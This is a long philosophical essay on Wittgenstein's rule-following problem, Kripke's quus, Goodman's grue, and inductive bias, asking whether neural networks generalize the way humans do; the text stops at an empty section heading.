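# Shared natural reactions and whether neural networks generalize as humans do

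## Why do the same examples fit more than one rule?

Anyone who learns from examples has to go beyond them. A child hears a few dozen animals called "dog" and then applies the word to dogs in general; a pupil works through a page of sums and then does sums that were not on the page. The teacher can give only finitely many examples of a rule that usually covers infinitely many cases, and more than one rule will fit any finite set of examples. Philosophers call this the rule-following problem and associate it above all with Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), the Austrian-born philosopher who taught at Cambridge. Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they ask how a program trained on data will generalize. People who have had the same teaching mostly generalize in the same way, but it is much less obvious that artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, generalize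 as people do.

Wittgenstein's main example, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), is an arithmetic lesson in which a teacher wants a pupil to write out series of numbers. They begin with the digits 0 to 9. The pupil copies them, perhaps with the teacher guiding his hand at first, and then has to continue alone. He may write digits at random, or he may make the same mistake every time, writing 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4 for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Wittgenstein denies that there is a sharp line between the two sorts of mistake, though we may be tempted to say that a pupil who makes the second sort has understood something, only the wrong thing. The teacher may or may not manage to correct the systematic mistake.

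Suppose a pupil has mastered the natural numbers by the usual criteria, and the teacher moves on to orders of the form "+n". Given "+2", the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and he passes tests up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher tells him to look at what he has done, but he sees nothing wrong. He says he thought that was how he was meant to do it, or he points to the series and replies, "But I went on in the same way."

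This deviant pupil is neither careless nor joking, which makes him hard to teach. Wittgenstein remarks that it would be no use to go back over the examples with him. The pupil already agrees that each number was two more than the last. Wittgenstein suggests that he naturally understands the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. His way and the teacher's give the same numbers up to 1000, so no example from that range can count against him. New examples from above 1000 might correct him about those numbers, but the teacher would still not know what he would do after 2000. Telling him to "always add the same amount" doesn't help, since he believes that he has. A formula may not help either, because he may apply it in his own way too.

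The teacher may object that he *meant* 1002 to follow 1000. Wittgenstein grants this, but asks what meaning that step involved. The teacher surely did not think of it in advance, and even if he did, he did not also think of 1868 after 1866 and 100036 after 100034. He would have answered "1002" if someone had asked him what follows 1000, but the pupil would have answered "1004" to the same question.

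When Wittgenstein says that a pupil's capacity to learn may come to an end, he adds that he is not speaking from experience and wants the reader to accept only that it might happen.

Nor does the problem depend on a rule with a visible seam at 1000. Take the series 2, 4, 6, 8. One formula for its nth term is 2n. Another is

2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4).

The formula 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, because one of the brackets is zero each time and so the product is zero. For n = 5 the product is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, so the fifth term is 10 + 24 = 34. The sixth is 132. If the product is multiplied by a constant c, the fifth term becomes 10 + 24c, which can be made equal to any number by choosing c. For example, c = 1/24 gives 11. A longer run of examples does not remove the difficulty, because each new example requires only one more bracket.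 With five hundred brackets, the formula matches every even number from 2 to 1000, and the next term can still be any number.

### Plus, quus and grue

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the problem its most discussed form in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57, and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant another function, quus, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as plus, and anyone who meant quus should now answer 5. Kripke calls the suggestion wild, but asks which fact about the person rules it out. The sceptic allows the person perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*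 (2022) explains. Kripke considers several candidates, including a disposition to give the sum, a mental image and the greater simplicity of addition, and concludes that none of them rules out quus. The argument also applies to words that have nothing to do with numbers. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's example of the "tabair", which is any table not found at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or any chair found there. A speaker who has never visited the tower has used "table" in a way that fits both meanings.

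Nelson Goodman (1906–1998), another American philosopher, had already posed a similar puzzle about prediction. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some chosen date and blue from then on. If the date lies in the future, every observation of green grass so far fits "grass is grue" as well as "grass is green", but the two hypotheses predict different colours for grass after that date. The observations alone do not explain why nobody expects grass to turn blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning by induction requires distinguishing "projectible" predicates, which a learner may carry over from old cases to new ones, from predicates like "grue".

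Goodman and Kripke pose different puzzles. Goodman takes the meanings of "green" and "grue" as settled and asks what the evidence supports, and so why we shouldn't predict that grass will go on being grue. Kripke asks what the speaker means. Hacking (1993), in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of "Grue"*, quotes Kripke's suggestion that perhaps in the past I meant grue by "green", so that I ought now to call the sky green and not the grass. Nobody in that case doubts the colour of the sky. Wittgenstein's lesson involves both difficulties, because the pupil has to work out from some examples what the teacher means, and the teacher has to work out from some answers what the pupil has learned. Both have been content with the evidence up to 1000.

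Goodman's kind of question is the easier one to investigate in a neural network. An engineer can enter 68 + 57 and read the output without deciding whether the network means plus, quus or nothing.

### How a network learns from examples

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, we can think of learning as looking for a function from examples of its input and output. Learning to pronounce words is finding a function from letters to sounds, and learning to read handwriting is finding one from the dots of an image to letters. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights, usually by gradient descent, which Mitchell's textbook chapter *Artificial Neural Networks* describes as tuning them to fit a set of input-output pairs as well as possible.

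A toy model with a single weight w can show the procedure. It takes the position n of a term in a series and returns w × n. The training examples are the four terms from before: 2 in first place, 4 in second, 6 in third and 8 in fourth. If w starts at 0.5, the model returns 1.5 for n = 3, where the example has 6. The training program squares the difference, which gives an error of 20.25, and then calculates how the error would change if w changed slightly. The slope is 2 × 3 × (1.5 − 6) = −27, so a larger w would reduce the error. The program increases w by a small step, say 0.01 × 27, from 0.5 to 0.77, and goes on to another example. After enough steps w settles at 2, and the model returns 10 for the fifth term. Large networks, which have billions of weights in many layers, are trained on the same principle.

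Now add a second weight, v, so that the toy returns

w × n + v × (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4).

On all four examples the product of the brackets is zero, so v doesn't affect the error. The slope for v is therefore zero, and training never changes it. If v starts at 0, the trained toy model continues the series with 10, and if v starts at 1, it continues with 34. Both versions fit the examples perfectly, and more training on the same four examples would change neither. Wittgenstein's teacher was in the same position when he went back over the numbers below 1000, where his rule and the pupil's give the same answers.

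The choice between 10 and 34 depended on the form of the function and the starting value of v, not on the examples. Inductive bias is the general name for whatever leads a learner to one generalization rather than others that fit its examples equally well. "Bias" here doesn't imply prejudice or a defect. In a real network, it comes from the arrangement of the layers, the starting weights and the details of the training procedure, and it is harder to identify than in the toy.

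Developers usually test how well a network generalizes by holding back some examples from training and measuring how well it does on them. The test is informative about inputs of the same sort, but a good score is much weaker evidence about inputs that differ in kind from the training examples, which are called "out of distribution". *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025), a mathematical paper on extending operations on lists, gives a simple example: engineers can train a network on lists of up to 20 items and still expect it to fail on lists of 20,000, or well before that. For a person who knows how to reverse a list, a longer list is just more work. But calling inputs "different in kind" is a judgment about what counts as going on in the same way, and the deviant pupil would presumably judge differently.

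Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the quus example to language models. They argue that a model's training data are like the speaker's finite history of sums, so success on any finite test, even one with out-of-distribution items, does not by itself show that the model has acquired the rule. As a point of logic this seems right, and it is also true of a child who passes an arithmetic exam. Barman and colleagues do see a difference between speakers and models, drawing on Kripke's own answer to the sceptic, which appeals to a community's practice of correction. Speakers are subject to that practice, while a model under test is compared only with a fixed list of past judgments. But if a teacher is right to trust the child's next answer more than the network's, the reason cannot be that the child's examples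 fit only one rule.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results about learning, show that no learner, however careful, can generalize from examples without a bias. For example, a panel of three lamps, each lit or dark, has eight possible patterns. An unknown rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner sees six of the patterns with their labels. The four patterns in which the first lamp is dark are all "no". The pattern with only the first lamp lit is "yes", and so is the pattern with only the first and third lit. Each of the two unseen patterns could be "yes" or "no", so four of the 256 rules still fit.

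| "Yes" if and only if | First and second lit, third dark | All three lit |
|---|---|---|
| the first lamp is lit | yes | yes |
| the first lamp is lit and the second is dark | no | no |
| the first lamp is lit, but not all three | yes | no |
| the first lamp is lit, and the second is not lit without the third | no | yes |

For each of the two unseen patterns, two of the four surviving rules give "yes" and two give "no". Most people would probably choose the top row. That choice gets both patterns right if the first rule is the true one, neither if the second is, and one under each of the others, an average of one out of two. Any other pair of guesses has the same average, so no way of learning from the six seen cases does better than chance when averaged over all the rules that fit them.

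Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, k^(n−m) functions still fit, and at every unseen input they divide equally among the k labels. For the lamps, that is 2^(8−6) = 4 functions, two for each answer. The textbook section *Limitations* states the same result by comparing any two predictors. The first does better on the unseen cases for as many of the fitting functions as the second does.

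Dietterich (1989), in *Limitations on Inductive Learning*, tested three learning programs, including a neural network, on concepts built from three yes/no variables, like the lamps. All three did very poorly over the full range of such concepts. We should expect this, because a learner can be good at some of the 256 rules only by being bad at others.

The theorem counts every function equally, including the vast majority that follow no describable pattern. Nobody supposes that regularities in the world are distributed that way, so the theorem is not evidence that learning fails in practice. It does imply that a learner that regularly does better than chance on new cases has a bias suited to those cases.

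It is hard to justify calling one rule more reasonable than another without already assuming that preference. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a relative of the 34 series, in which a function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The natural guess is f(x) = x, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits too. (To keep everything finite, they use a system with only nineteen numbers, which wraps round like a clock.) A statistician might defend the first guess because it comes from a small family, the straight lines. This system has 361 of them, compared with 130,321 formulas with powers up to x³, which are enough to fit almost anything. But the rival also belongs to a family of 361, the formulas that begin x³ − 4x². That family looks rigged, but rejecting it for that reason relies on the preference the statistician was trying to justify. Appealing to simplicity raises a similar problem, because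 which rule is simpler depends on the language used to describe them.

Experience cannot supply the first bias either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from inputs to answers. Each day they all receive one input, and only those that give the right answer survive. If the original population contained every possible function in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days will do no better than chance on the fourth, despite their perfect record. Selection passes on a useful bias only if the population was uneven at the start. The same is true of a program that tries to learn from past problems how to approach new ones.

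So human beings have an inductive bias, whatever mixture of evolution and upbringing it comes from, and so does any network that generalizes at all. The deviant pupil's bias is no weaker than his teacher's, and he continues the series with complete confidence. But the two biases differ at a point the lessons never reached, so he makes a deviant generalization, a way of continuing that fits every example but that almost no human teacher would have expected or accepted. The counting argument neither requires nor rules out a match between a network's bias and the human one. Is the bias of actual networks similar enough to ours that they will seldom generalize in deviant ways?

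## What did Wittgenstein mean by natural reactions and a form of life?

Wittgenstein never gives the teacher an argument that would persuade the deviant pupil. He ends §185 of *Philosophical Investigations*, a book of numbered remarks, by comparing the pupil to someone who naturally reacts to a pointing hand by looking along it from finger-tip to wrist. Most people look from wrist to finger-tip and on to whatever lies beyond, and they have no reason for doing so. A teacher could try to correct this person by drawing an arrow, but the person may read the arrow backwards too. Words would help if the person already knew some, but pointing plays a large part in how people teach children their first words. Wittgenstein says in §6 that pointing has this role because human beings happen to be like that, and that we can imagine it otherwise.

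A natural reaction, in this sense, is a creature's response to a gesture, an example or training, made without relying on a reason or an interpretation. The arithmetic lesson depends on such reactions from the start. The teacher underlines figures and writes them under one another to help the pupil see how the digits 0 to 9 recur in the tens, and at some point the pupil continues alone or he doesn't. Wittgenstein says in §145 that the effect of any further explanation depends on the pupil's reaction.

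### Where reasons give out

We say that the formula for a series determines what comes next, and in §189 Wittgenstein asks what we use that sentence for. We may use it to describe people whose training has led them all to take the same step at the same point when they hear "add 3". He contrasts them with people who hear the same words but don't know what to do, and with people who react to them with perfect certainty, but each in a different way.

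Wittgenstein finds a similar temptation in the way we think about machines (§§193–194). If we know how a machine works, its future movements can seem to be in it already, like objects in a drawer, but only when we use the machine, or a diagram of it, as a symbol for a certain way of moving. The wheels in a diagram never slip because we work out how they turn. When we predict what an actual machine will do, we remember that its parts may bend, break or melt.

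In §198 an imagined objector says that a rule cannot show anyone what to do, since whatever he does will accord with it on some interpretation. Wittgenstein replies that an interpretation cannot support the rule, because it hangs in the air along with what it interprets. If the teacher explains "+2" as "write the next number but one", the pupil has to apply that sentence as well. Wittgenstein suggests that the connection between a signpost and the way a walker turns is perhaps only that the walker has been trained to react to it in a certain way, and now does. The objector protests that this explains how people came to go by signposts, but not what going by one consists in. Wittgenstein answers that he has also said that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. He adds in §199 that there could not have been just one occasion on which someone obeyed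 a rule.

In §201 Wittgenstein states the paradox that if every course of action can be made out to accord with a rule, then it can also be made out to conflict with it, so there is neither accord nor conflict. Kripke built his sceptic's case on this remark, but Wittgenstein immediately calls the paradox a misunderstanding. It arises because we give one interpretation after another, and each satisfies us only until we think of the next. He concludes that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that it shows in what we call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases. He would keep the word "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule with another, which a walker who turns left at the signpost does not do.

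In §206 Wittgenstein asks who is right if two people react differently to the same order and the same training. Instead of answering, he describes an explorer in a country with an unknown language, and asks when the explorer would say that the people there give orders, obey them or rebel against them. The explorer has to go by what human beings commonly do, which Wittgenstein calls "the system of reference" for interpreting an unknown language. In §207 he describes a harder case. The people's behaviour looks intelligible, and the sounds they make seem to matter, because if we gag one of them, their actions fall into confusion. But there is no regular connection between the sounds and the actions, so the explorer can never learn the language. Wittgenstein thinks there is too little regularity here for us to call it a language.

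A single person can fail in the same way. In §237 a man runs one point of a pair of compasses along a line that serves as his "rule", while the other point draws a second line. He keeps changing the opening of the compasses, apparently with great care and always watching the first line, but nobody can find any regularity in what he does or learn it from him. The deviant pupil is a much milder case, because his teacher can state what the pupil is doing and could learn to do it.

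The teacher's own justifications also come to an end, so at 1000 he has no more reasons to draw on than the pupil has. In §211 Wittgenstein asks how the pupil can know how to continue a pattern by himself, and replies, "Well, how do I know?" If the question is whether he has reasons, they will soon give out, and then he will act without reasons. In §217 he compares this to digging until the spade turns on bedrock, where he is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do." In §219 he says that he obeys the rule blindly, meaning that he no longer chooses between possible continuations, not that he is careless. Other continuations fit the examples, but it doesn't follow that he considered them and picked one (§213). Nor does he need an intuition to pick one for him, since an inner voice could also guide him wrong.

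### Agreement in judgments

People hardly ever quarrel over arithmetic, even though they act without reasons when they follow its rules. Wittgenstein notes in §240 that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule, and he counts this as part of the framework on which our language works. An objector in §241 takes him to be saying that human agreement decides what is true and what is false. Wittgenstein answers that what people *say* is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. He calls this agreement in "form of life", not in opinions.

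Wittgenstein writes in §242 that communication needs agreement in judgments as well as in definitions. Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, explains this with a ruler. We may all agree that a certain rod is a metre long, but we can't measure with it unless we also agree on how to lay it alongside things and read off their length. And if we all measured that way but never got the same result, there would be no such practice as measuring. Measuring requires that results mostly agree across many people and many objects, but agreement doesn't make a particular result true. Ten people may misread the same ruler and all be wrong about the length of a table.

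Our practices also depend on nature being regular. In §142 Wittgenstein imagines that lumps of cheese often grow or shrink suddenly for no obvious reason. Weighing cheese to fix its price would then lose its point, even though nobody had found a mistake in the practice. Other language-games, his word for uses of language together with the actions that belong to them, would also lose their point if rule and exception changed places or became about equally common. Presumably the same is true of arithmetic lessons. One pupil who writes 1004 puzzles his teacher, but if half of every class departed from the usual series, each child at a different number, the order "+2" would have little point. So it matters to Wittgenstein's account that deviant pupils are rare, though he never says how rare they have to be.

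### What comes before teaching, and what teaching adds

It is easy to confuse the reactions a child has before any teaching, the reactions that teaching produces, and the practices in which people correct one another. Wittgenstein's remarks about pain begin with reactions that come before teaching. When a hurt child cries, adults talk to him and teach him exclamations and later sentences, which take the place of the crying (§244). If human beings showed no outward signs of pain, nobody could teach a child the word "toothache" (§257).

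He wrote about causes in the same way in a 1937 notebook, parts of which later appeared as "Cause and Effect: Intuitive Awareness". Van Gennip traces the text's history in *On the Origin and Compilation of 'Cause and Effect'*. Wittgenstein argues that certainty comes before doubt, because uncertainty could never lead to action. In the simplest form of the game, people determine the cause, and only later do they doubt. In a passage that Hacker quotes, he says that language grows on "steady" forms of life and "regular ways of acting". He compares the order of development to that of ploughs, since we believe that simple ploughs came before complicated ones.

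People have to be trained, however, to follow signposts or to bring a slab when a builder shouts "Slab!" In the *Brown Book*, which he dictated in English in the mid-1930s, Wittgenstein uses "trained" as we use it of animals, and lists example, reward and punishment as the means. People also have to learn to write number series, so when he says in §185 that it "comes natural" to the deviant pupil to take the order as he does, he must be describing how the pupil responds to teaching, not something untaught. The pupil has no more reason for responding this way than the cat has for looking at a finger. Training produces a reaction only in a learner who already responds to training in some ways and not in others. In machine learning terms, these tendencies show the learner's inductive bias.

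A practice in which people correct each other requires more than either kind of reaction. A dog that sits at a whistle reacts as its trainer wants, but it doesn't correct other dogs. In §208 Wittgenstein describes how a teacher gets a pupil to continue an ornamental pattern. The teacher does it, the pupil does it after him, and the teacher influences him by signs of agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement. The pupil also learns the words "same" and "uniform" from exercises like this, and can then use them to judge and correct his own work and other people's.

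Custom also affects what we are willing to call someone's reaction. Suppose that two people from a tribe that has no games sit at a board and go through the moves of a chess game, with all the usual thoughts. We would say that they were playing chess. But suppose they yell and stamp their feet instead, in a way that suitable rules would translate into a game of chess. Wittgenstein asks in §200 what right we would have to say that they are playing. Boncompagni (2015), in *Elucidating Forms of Life*, quotes a related note of 1944 about a pupil learning a rule. The pupil's reaction is our guarantee that he has understood, but only in particular surroundings, as there is "no such thing as a facial expression without a face".

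In §157 Wittgenstein imagines people who train "human beings or creatures of some other kind" as reading-machines, to say aloud what is on a page. At first a pupil gets an occasional word right by accident, and later the trainer says that he can read. It makes no sense to ask which word the pupil really read first, because "reading" here means reacting to written signs in certain ways, and what changed was his behaviour as a whole. We could answer the same question about a mechanical device such as a pianola by saying that it read only once someone had connected certain parts. A neural network resembles both the pupil and the pianola, because engineers train it on examples but can also inspect its parts.

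### One form of life or many?

Wittgenstein relies a good deal on agreement in form of life but hardly explains the phrase. Hacker finds it only three times in the main text of the *Investigations*, and Boncompagni finds two more uses in what the first editors printed as Part II. Boncompagni's later book, *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life* (2022), confirms that Wittgenstein never defined it. When he corrected an early English translation, he accepted "way of living" for the German *Lebensform*.

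In the *Brown Book*, Wittgenstein wrote that to imagine a certain use of language is to imagine a culture, and in a German revision of 1936 he replaced "culture" with "form of life". One of his examples is a people who have no common word for light blue and dark blue, and call them "Cambridge" and "Oxford". If we ask a man of this tribe what the two have in common, he will be inclined to say "Nothing". He may see the colours exactly as we do, but he doesn't go on from one to the other as we would.

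Boncompagni shows that interpreters disagree about whether there is one human form of life or many. They also disagree about whether a form of life is something we could observe and describe, as an anthropologist would, or a condition for there being any meaning at all, which is called the transcendental reading. Her book adds a third question, whether forms of life are natural or cultural. Interpreters combine answers to these questions in more ways than one might expect. J. F. M. Hunter, an early commentator, thought that there was only one human form of life and that it was a biological fact about each human being. On his reading, a machine could not share it, whatever answers the machine gave, so the reading doesn't help anyone predict how a machine will continue a series.

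Hacker defends the opposite view, that forms of life are cultural and there are many of them. He considers it a misreading to say that we could not understand creatures who looked at a pointing finger instead of where it points, or who found it natural to write 1004 after 1000 when adding 2. He argues that continuing the numbers as we do is not biologically natural, since some societies were satisfied with "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, many". Strange concepts can also become intelligible once we imagine a setting for them. Hacker compares measuring with elastic rulers, which philosophers have doubted anyone could do, to exchanging currencies at fluctuating rates.

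Hacker has good evidence that counting is cultural, but it concerns reactions that teaching produces and does not show that every reaction teaching relies on is cultural too. A society that counts to five and then says "many" still has to teach its children the number words, and the children have to respond to being shown and encouraged. If sharing a form of life means taking part in a group's practices, as Hacker reads it, the phrase itself does not exclude a participant with a different body or origin. But Hacker also doubts that "Do they share our form of life?" can be answered without some particular purpose in mind. He thinks the Elizabethans did not share ours, though they spoke our language. Anyone who asks the question about a machine would have to say which practice they mean.

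Stanley Cavell (1926–2018), an American philosopher, thought forms of life had both a "vertical", biological side and a "horizontal" one, the differences between cultures. According to Public Seminar's *Remembering philosopher Stanley Cavell* (2018), he was arguing against readers who took Wittgenstein to treat language as a system of rules. In a passage that *Who are we?* (2015) quotes in full, Cavell says that we learn words in certain contexts and then have to project them into others. No universal or book of rules ensures that we will do this, or that we will do it in the same way. We mostly do because we share interests and feelings, a sense of humour, and a sense of what is outrageous, what is similar to what else, and what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness. Cavell calls this "all the whirl of organism Wittgenstein calls 'forms of life'", and finds it terrifying that human speech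 and community rest on nothing more.

Cavell's list includes much more than the arithmetic lesson seems to need. Perhaps someone with no sense of humour could still learn "+2". But it is hard to see what besides the interests and feelings on his list would lead a speaker to apply words such as "cruel" or "joke" to new cases as we do. A machine that lacked them might still project our words as we do for a long time. On Cavell's view, it would agree with us without having what makes us agree with one another, and we would lack our usual grounds for expecting the agreement to continue.

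Jonathan Lear, another American philosopher, took up Cavell's list in three papers of the 1980s and used the word "mindedness" for what it describes. He considers two answers to the question of what 7 + 5 equals: 12, and "anything at all, just as long as everyone is so minded". A reader of the later Wittgenstein may see some truth in the second answer. Lear denies that it is an ordinary truth about human beings, because then 7 + 5 would have equalled something else if we had been "other minded", and he thinks we can't make sense of that possibility. When we try to think of people whose mindedness is fundamentally different, we end up with nonsense. So adding "for us" to "7 + 5 is 12" does not, in the end, qualify it.

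If Lear is right, a machine would either be minded as we are or not be minded at all, in which case its outputs would be marks that happened to look like sums. This seems too strict for the deviant pupil, whom we understand rather well and whose rule we can write down. Lear could reply that we understand him only because he agrees with us about nearly everything else, including what it is to add 4. That reply seems fair, but then Lear's argument rules out only a total difference, not local ones like the pupil's. *Who are we?* raises a further difficulty, developed from a criticism by the philosopher John McDowell. Lear wants to vindicate our way of going on by ruling out the others. To do that, we would need at least a glimpse of another way, but anything more than a glimpse would show that ours was not the only one.

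Meredith Williams thinks it is a mistake to separate the animal from the cultural at all. In *The Human Form of Life* (2024), a reply to Boncompagni's book, she holds that in the important sense there is one human form of life, because language enters into every part of how human beings live. She accepts that there are many in a "less profound" sense, as cultures differ. A metre stick is a cultural standard, but the technique of using it has to suit creatures with flexible hands, coordinated eyes and backs that bend. Learning first words also depends on the body and on other people. Adult and child both look at the ball and at each other while they say "ball", and the adult's competence makes up for what the child doesn't yet know. Williams thinks the child can't yet tell the word from the thing, so he is learning what the thing *is* rather than a label for it.

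If Williams is right, a machine that had never had a body or a first teacher would not share this form of life. Her account of learning "ball" supports this better than her account of the metre stick does. A surveyor's laser has no hands and can't bend down, but it gets the same lengths as we do, and Wittgenstein asks for constancy in results in §242. The laser therefore seems to be measuring, though people had to build it and decide what its readings were for.

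Boncompagni doubts that Wittgenstein had a theory of forms of life. She thinks he had many cultures in mind in the 1930s and later moved towards a single human way of living. In 1951 he wrote that he wanted to regard a certain kind of certainty as a form of life, "as something animal", but added that he had expressed this very badly and probably thought it badly too. Boncompagni treats the phrase "form of life" as a tool for directing philosophers' attention to the life in which words are used. Williams objects that the phrase has to mean something before it can be used to direct attention to anything. Olli Lagerspetz considers the whole debate rather alien to Wittgenstein's concerns.

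Wittgenstein is sometimes less sweeping than his interpreters. In a notebook from the early 1940s, which Boncompagni quotes, he imagines arriving in a foreign country where people speak a foreign language. He says we might easily find something there that we would call giving and following orders, or we might not, and that there may be a people who have nothing that corresponds to our greeting. He compares their life with ours one activity at a time. Similarly, a creature or a machine might count as we do but have no idea what it is to greet someone.

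## Does shared reaction make an answer correct, or only common?

Suppose 9,990 of 10,000 pupils who continued the series "+2" past 1000 wrote 1002. Someone who knows this can confidently predict what the next pupil will write without having an opinion about why 1002 is right. They could predict the answer just as well for a question that most children get wrong.

The predictive question about the pupil at 1000 is how likely a given learner is to write 1002. The constitutive question is what makes 1002 the right continuation. An answer to one need not answer the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, who never carries when she adds, so she gets 28 for 19 + 19. Anyone who knows her habit can predict that answer, but it is still wrong. If a bored pupil writes numbers at random, we know which answer would be right but can't predict his. Kripke makes the same point when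 he writes that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive". If someone meant addition by "plus", it follows that she *should* answer 125 to 68 + 57 to keep to that meaning, but not that she *will*.

Wittgenstein's remarks on natural reactions help explain why people agree. Philosophers dispute whether this agreement also helps make an answer right, and their positions have different consequences for machines. Two imaginary networks will help compare these positions. The steady network gives the sum of any two numbers that anyone ever enters. The straying network gives the sum when the numbers are below a certain size and answers 5 otherwise.

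### Dispositions

The most direct way to connect the two questions is to say that what Jones means by "+" is whatever he is disposed to answer. An experimenter who could predict all of Jones's answers would then know what he meant. Kripke objects that people are disposed to make mistakes, as Smith is, and that a disposition determines what someone would say, not what she ought to say. He also objects that nobody has enough time or memory to add most numbers. Jones's dispositions therefore fit addition and a function that differs from it only for numbers too large for him to add equally well.

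Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher, replies that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that can't actually occur. A glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could break there without becoming a different sort of thing, but Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. Jones would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, but nobody thinks he therefore has the potential to become world champion.

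Jared Warren tries to deal with mistakes by counting only normal situations, in which Jones is not drunk, exhausted or drugged. On his account, Jones means addition if, in these situations, the proportion of answers other than the sum approaches zero as the number of questions grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Jones could give the same answers while meaning some relative of quus and repeatedly getting it wrong. Warren could reply that this begs the question, because in his view to mean addition is to have this disposition. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* consider this reply and answer that Warren still has to say which situations are normal without assuming that Jones means addition.

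If Warren is right, the steady network means addition in whatever sense Jones does. What the straying network means depends on what is normal for it. An engineer who finds that long numbers overflow its memory will probably treat the 5s as errors, like the mistakes a person makes when drunk. If nothing is interfering with the network, we seem to have no reason to deny that it computes something like quus.

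### Kripke's community

In the "sceptical solution" he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke concedes to the sceptic that no fact about Jones makes it true that he means addition. The solution instead explains when we may assert "Jones means addition" and what use the assertion is to us. We may assert it when Jones's answers agree with the community's in enough cases, especially simple ones, and his wrong answers usually look like slips in a procedure he shares with us, rather than bizarre. The practice is useful because, for example, someone buying five apples needs to tell grocers who add as she does from grocers with quus-like inclinations. Kripke presents all of this as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, and does not endorse it.

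Kripke's condition governs what we may say about Jones, and doesn't make the value of 68 + 57 a matter of majority vote. A teacher may accept that Jones means addition because his answers agree with hers, but to prove the sum she would calculate it rather than cite their agreement. If somebody asks what it is for her to mean addition, however, the only answer Kripke's solution offers is more agreement.

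Boghossian and others argue that the solution is incoherent. Even if sentences about meaning don't state facts, there must be right and wrong occasions for using them, and the sceptic's argument applies to these too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Glenn, who says "Let's write a fugue!", which expresses a plan rather than describing anything. Presumably it is correct for him to say this if he plans to write a fugue. But his past use also fits a rule that makes the sentence correct if he plans to write a fugue, until some future date, and correct if he plans to write a novel after that. Something has to exclude this second rule, but the sceptic has already denied that there are any facts that could.

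George Wilson defends Kripke's Wittgenstein by arguing that the sceptic refutes only the idea that speakers first pick out a property and thereby fix a standard for all later uses of a word. On this reading, there are still facts about meaning, but they get settled over time. This may suit a word like "game", whose boundaries people do settle as they use it. It suits "+2" less well, because it seems to leave the pupil nothing to get wrong at numbers nobody has yet reached.

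The steady network meets Kripke's condition, just as Jones does, since the condition doesn't require a brain or a childhood, though a community might refuse to judge machines by it. We could also say that the straying network means addition, but we would have to take this back once it strayed. We could still say that a network means addition if it sometimes drops a carry, but we would soon stop saying so if it answered 5 to 68 + 57. So on Kripke's account, the kind of mistake matters as well as the number of mistakes.

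### Pettit on correction

Philip Pettit gives the majority a more modest role. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, he imagines creatures who are like us but don't yet follow rules, and asks which ordinary practices would lead them to do so. He starts with a pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors for food. The pigeon recognises new triangular doors whatever their colour, and an engineer could build a simple robot that did the same, but neither is trying to conform to anything. Pettit's creatures come closer to following rules when they begin to hunt together, because each has to think about a kind of animal, which they might call a "tigroo", and expect the others to have the same kind in mind. Yet if two of them disagree about whether something is a tigroo, they can walk away. Each has only his own reaction to go by, so there is nothing for him to be mistaken about.

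This changes once they teach one another. Teacher and learner assume they are after the same pattern, so when they disagree, one of them must have gone wrong, perhaps because he is standing too far away or has poor eyesight. They ask what most of the others would say to find out which. For Pettit the majority view is mostly evidence, since a person who disagrees with everyone about a colour is more likely to be colour-blind than to be the only one seeing it properly. He makes an exception for matters of more or less arbitrary convention, such as whether a telephone booth counts as a box. Arithmetic presumably belongs with the colours, since most of a class can forget to carry and get the wrong answer.

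Alexander Miller, who co-wrote the encyclopedia's article, suggested that earlier versions of this story may presuppose the rule-following they are supposed to explain. Pettit replies that the creatures don't have to reason about any of this, so long as they act as if there were a common pattern and look for an obstacle when they disagree. This seems a good account of how a creature comes to treat its own answer as possibly wrong. It is less clear that the account identifies which pattern the creatures share, since a quus-like variant of that pattern may fit everything they have ever agreed or argued about.

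On Pettit's account, the steady network might be no more than a very well-trained pigeon. For the straying network, we would want to know how it responds when someone objects to an answer of 5. If it treated the objection as a sign that something had gone wrong, looked for the cause and allowed for it afterwards, it would be doing much of what Pettit's creatures do. If further training just replaced the 5s with other answers, the network would still be like the pigeon.

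### Refusing the demand

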